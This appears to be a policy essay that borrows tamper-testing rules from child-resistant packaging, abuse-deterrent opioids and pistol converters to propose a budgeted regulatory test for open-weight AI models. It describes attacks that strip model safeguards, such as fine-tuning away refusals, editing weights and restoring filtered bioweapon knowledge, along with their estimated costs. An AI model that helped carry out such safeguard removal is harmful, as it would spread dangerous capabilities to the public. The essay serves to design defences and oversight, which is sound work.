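In the CPSC's test for child-resistant packaging, at least 85% of children must be unable to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must be unable to open it over the full ten (*Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*). The test starts with 50 children. The package passes if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five open it in total. It fails if 11 or more open it in the first five minutes or 15 or more open it in total. If the result is in between, another 50 children are tested, up to a maximum of 200.

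For pills in separate blisters, a test failure means that a child gets at more than eight pills, or at enough to seriously harm a 25-pound child if that number is lower. The test therefore measures access to a dangerous dose.

The second panel consists of 100 adults aged 50 to 70. At least 90% must open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close another within one minute. Until a 1995 CPSC rule changed the test, the adults were aged 18 to 45. Packaging World's *Elder-Friendly Rules May Eliminate Some Child-Resistant Packages* reported that the commission had received complaints since the 1970s that some packages were too hard to open.

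Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the commission, estimated in 1996 that the packaging had cut young children's deaths from swallowing prescription drugs by up to 45%. In 1984, however, the economist Kip Viscusi had argued that safety caps made parents less careful and that people left awkward caps off. If he was right, a package that is too hard for adults to open may protect children less than a slightly easier one, which is a good reason to test packages on both children and adults.

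### Opioids: deterrence measured against other products

Some people crush opioid tablets to snort or inject them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages manufacturers to make this harder. Its 2015 guidance, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*, defines abuse-deterrent properties as those that meaningfully deter abuse, "even if they do not fully prevent abuse". The guidance is not binding, but a company that wants to describe its drug as abuse-deterrent on the label needs evidence that satisfies the agency.

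The tests assume that the tamperer already abuses opioids. Laboratory staff try to defeat the tablet's protections, first with simple tools such as spoons and coffee grinders and then with more sophisticated methods, and record how much effort it takes. Once a method works, the laboratory does not have to try more difficult ones. The FDA suggests asking people who abuse opioids how they would tamper with the tablet. Further studies measure how the altered drug enters the blood and how much experienced users like it.

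The FDA sets no fixed pass mark because it expects the technology to improve. It compares each new drug with those already on sale, and if a similar abuse-deterrent drug exists, the new drug should be tested against it. The standard therefore rises as protection improves. OpenAI, by contrast, compared gpt-oss with existing open models, a standard that loosens as those models become more dangerous.

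In the best-known case, a harder-to-crush version of Purdue Pharma's OxyContin went on sale in August 2010, and abuse of the drug fell and then levelled off, according to *Protocol*, the published plan for a study of overdoses. *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment*, a review, cites a study in which new non-medical use of OxyContin among people aged 12 to 21 fell by half between 2010 and 2012. Their non-medical use of other prescription opioids did not show the same fall.

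Some users may have moved to heroin. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the research on this limited and its findings mixed, and notes evidence that the switch began before 2010. There is clearer evidence that people changed how they took Opana ER, another painkiller. After its manufacturer made the tablets harder to crush, abuse shifted from snorting to injecting, and the FDA linked the injecting to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. In 2017 the agency asked the company to withdraw the drug, and it did. Abuse-deterrent technologies also do not stop people from swallowing too many tablets, as the FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* acknowledges.

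Attackers can switch in the same way. If a developer blocks one kind of fine-tuning, an attacker may edit the weights directly, supply documents in the prompt or download another developer's unprotected model. A test has to cover the other ways of attacking the same model. Testing one model can't account for attackers who switch to another, so the benefit of a strict rule depends on how many comparable models it covers.

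### Pistols: common household tools

Criminals can turn some semi-automatic pistols into machine guns by attaching a small device called a converter. California's AB 1127 became law on 10 October 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Firearms* (2025). Since 1 July 2026, it has barred dealers from selling pistols with a particular trigger design if someone can readily convert them "by hand or with common household tools" (quoted in CalMatters). According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the law covers a pistol only if attaching the converter is enough by itself to make it a machine gun, and a separate regulation defines "common household tools".

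The assumed tamperer is an ordinary person at home who already has a converter. The law sets no limit in minutes or dollars, so a court may have to decide what "readily" means. The test is pass or fail, depending on whether the pistol fits the definition.

The ban has exceptions for sales to the police and for stock that dealers acquired before 2026. *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, a fact sheet from the gun-control group Everytown, points out that manufacturers can redesign their pistols and sell them again. Glock, whose pistols were the main target, announced in October 2025 that it would discontinue many models, and it soon introduced a new range. It presented this as a business decision. Gun-rights groups challenged the law in federal court that October. Unlike New Jersey's personalized-handgun law, AB 1127 took effect on a fixed date, so nobody could postpone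 it by keeping a better product off the market.

Chicago has tried to reach the same result by suing Glock. Its March 2024 lawsuit alleged that the company knew how easily criminals could convert its pistols and chose not to change the design. The city said its police had recovered more than 1,100 converted Glocks in two years. A court in such a case must decide whether the company behaved unreasonably, without a list of tools to apply. California's law combines the two approaches. The version of the bill described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2025) also required gun companies to take reasonable steps against converters.

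### A budgeted test for models

The engine limits and the packaging panels are the best starting points, because outsiders can repeat both tests. A comparable rule for open-weight models could have five parts:

- **Attack budget.** The regulator states how much computing, data and skill the testers may use.
- **Independent testers.** The regulator chooses them, and they see the defence before they plan their attacks.
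- **Limit on harmfulness.** No attack within the budget may raise the model above a set score on a private test of the danger in question.
- **Floor on usefulness.** An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its ability, both in general and in the dangerous subject.
- **Expiry date.** A pass allows the developer to distribute the model for a year.

The next table shows what attackers could buy with three different budgets. The attackers are illustrative, but the prices come from the earlier calculation for a 5,000-step run, which was about $20 for a model with 8 billion parameters and $175 for one with 70 billion.

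| Assumed attacker | Computing | Runs on the smaller model | Runs on the larger model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with published instructions | $200 | 10 | 1 | Public |
| Skilled individual | $7,000 | 350 | 40 | Public |
| Funded group | $800,000 | 40,000 | About 4,600 | $200,000 of specialist data |

The funded group spends $1 million in all, close to the €1 million budget that the EU's Code of Practice uses for attackers who try to steal unpublished weights.

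Many defences for finished models would fail at the first budget, since Zloczower and colleagues' attack would cost about $7. The main fine-tuning attack in the Deep Ignorance experiment would cost about $93, which is also within that budget, although it used specialist data that an amateur would lack. The regulator would have to say whether testers may also supply documents in the prompt, because filtering gives little protection against that.

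The harmfulness test needs enough questions that a model is unlikely to exceed the limit by luck. Suppose each question has four options and the limit is 30% correct. A model that knows nothing and guesses would score 25% on average. It would exceed the limit about one time in ten on a test of 100 questions, but almost never on a test of 1,000.

The rule also needs an equivalent of the adult panel, or developers may repeat TP-Link's mistake. Testers could fine-tune the model for 100 ordinary tasks, such as translation or medical note-taking, and require it to perform about as well on at least 90 of them as an undefended version fine-tuned the same way.

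The pass mark for the child test is harder to apply to AI models. A package can pass even if 15% of children open it within five minutes. If each attack run had an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who made 40 runs would have a 1 − 0.85⁴⁰ = 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once, which is all the attacker needs. A model should therefore fail if any run succeeds.

If 40 independent attack runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would need about 14 attempts on average, which would cost roughly $2,450 for the larger model. Testers should therefore make more attempts than the assumed attacker could, and choose them more cleverly. They can start with the cheapest attack and stop when one works, as the FDA recommends for tablets, so that only strong defences are expensive to test.

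Expiry works differently for weights than for engines. When the year ends, the developer and hosting sites would have to stop distributing the model until it passed again, but existing copies would still work. The original budget must therefore allow for attacks getting cheaper while people keep using them. If the cost of a given attack halved every year, a test meant to cover three years of use by the skilled individual would need a budget of $7,000 × 2³ = $56,000.

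A product that fails a tampering test need not be banned. Under the engine regulation, a manufacturer may leave a screw within reach if the engine stays clean at every position of the screw. Similarly, a developer could publish a model whose safeguards are easy to remove if the worst version the testers produced was still acceptable. A model that never had dangerous abilities would pass without a tamper defence if the testers could not add any.

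### When one person's success is everyone's

The packaging test uses a typical-user benchmark, which bases the required resistance on what ordinary members of a group can do. This makes sense for bottles because a child who opens one does not open anyone else's. The CPSC allows for some learning, as the two children may watch each other and both see the demonstration.

Anyone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can post the altered version for everyone. Suppose 5,000 people try, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If someone who succeeds shares the altered model, the typical user, whose own attempt failed, can use it without any skill, so a model that resists 99.9% of its attackers could be no safer than one that resists none.

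Tampering can also spread among engines, because somebody who invents a tool for defeating an engine's seals can sell it to thousands of owners. Under the regulation, making a special tool counts as an extraordinary measure that the manufacturer may ignore, but buying one on general sale does not. A rule on models could treat published attack scripts and copies with the safeguards removed like tools on general sale. However, the EPA can respond to a new tool by changing the requirements for later engines, and tampering with each older engine still requires somebody to buy the tool and use it. A model with its safeguards removed is ready to use, and copying it costs almost nothing. The regulator therefore has to assess before release what the most capable attacker is likely to make available to everybody else.

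The law could also penalize people who share stripped models. Federal regulations already forbid selling parts that defeat emission controls, with a maximum penalty of $4,454 per part as of 2016. A similar ban could persuade hosting sites to remove stripped models, but would do less against anonymous uploads. Half a million trucks lost their emission controls even though the sellers were companies with addresses and inventory, so a ban on copying files is unlikely to do better.

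The largest models need so many chips that few people could run a stripped copy, which is a better argument for the typical-user benchmark. But one person can run a copy on rented machines and sell access to others, who need only a web browser, so size limits how many people can provide a stripped model more than how many can use one.

The alternative is a most-capable-attacker benchmark, which sets the budget by the best-equipped attacker likely to target the model. This excludes a government that can train a comparable model, because it has little reason to remove the safeguards from someone else's, and requiring resistance to it would achieve very little. The most capable likely attacker also depends on the safeguard. Many skilled enthusiasts dislike refusals and remove them with no criminal purpose, so a test of refusals should assume at least a skilled individual's budget. Restoring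 filtered knowledge of biological weapons requires specialist data and a reason to collect it. Fewer people have both, and those who do may not want to publish the result. The sharing of modified models may therefore weaken filtering less than it weakens refusals, though nobody has tested this.

Developers could object that this benchmark would amount to a ban, since no published defence is known to withstand a funded group. That is largely true for models with very dangerous abilities, but other models could still pass.

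The cost of testing is a stronger objection. A $1 million test would add less than 1% to the cost of a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but it is more than twice the value of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining contract. The regulator could reserve the largest budget for models that cheaper attacks have already shown to be worryingly capable, and for models close to them in general ability.

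The typical-user benchmark still suits accidental damage. If a hospital accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on patient notes, the damage affects only the hospital's own copy. Testing for this kind of damage would take only harmless training data and the amateur's $200.
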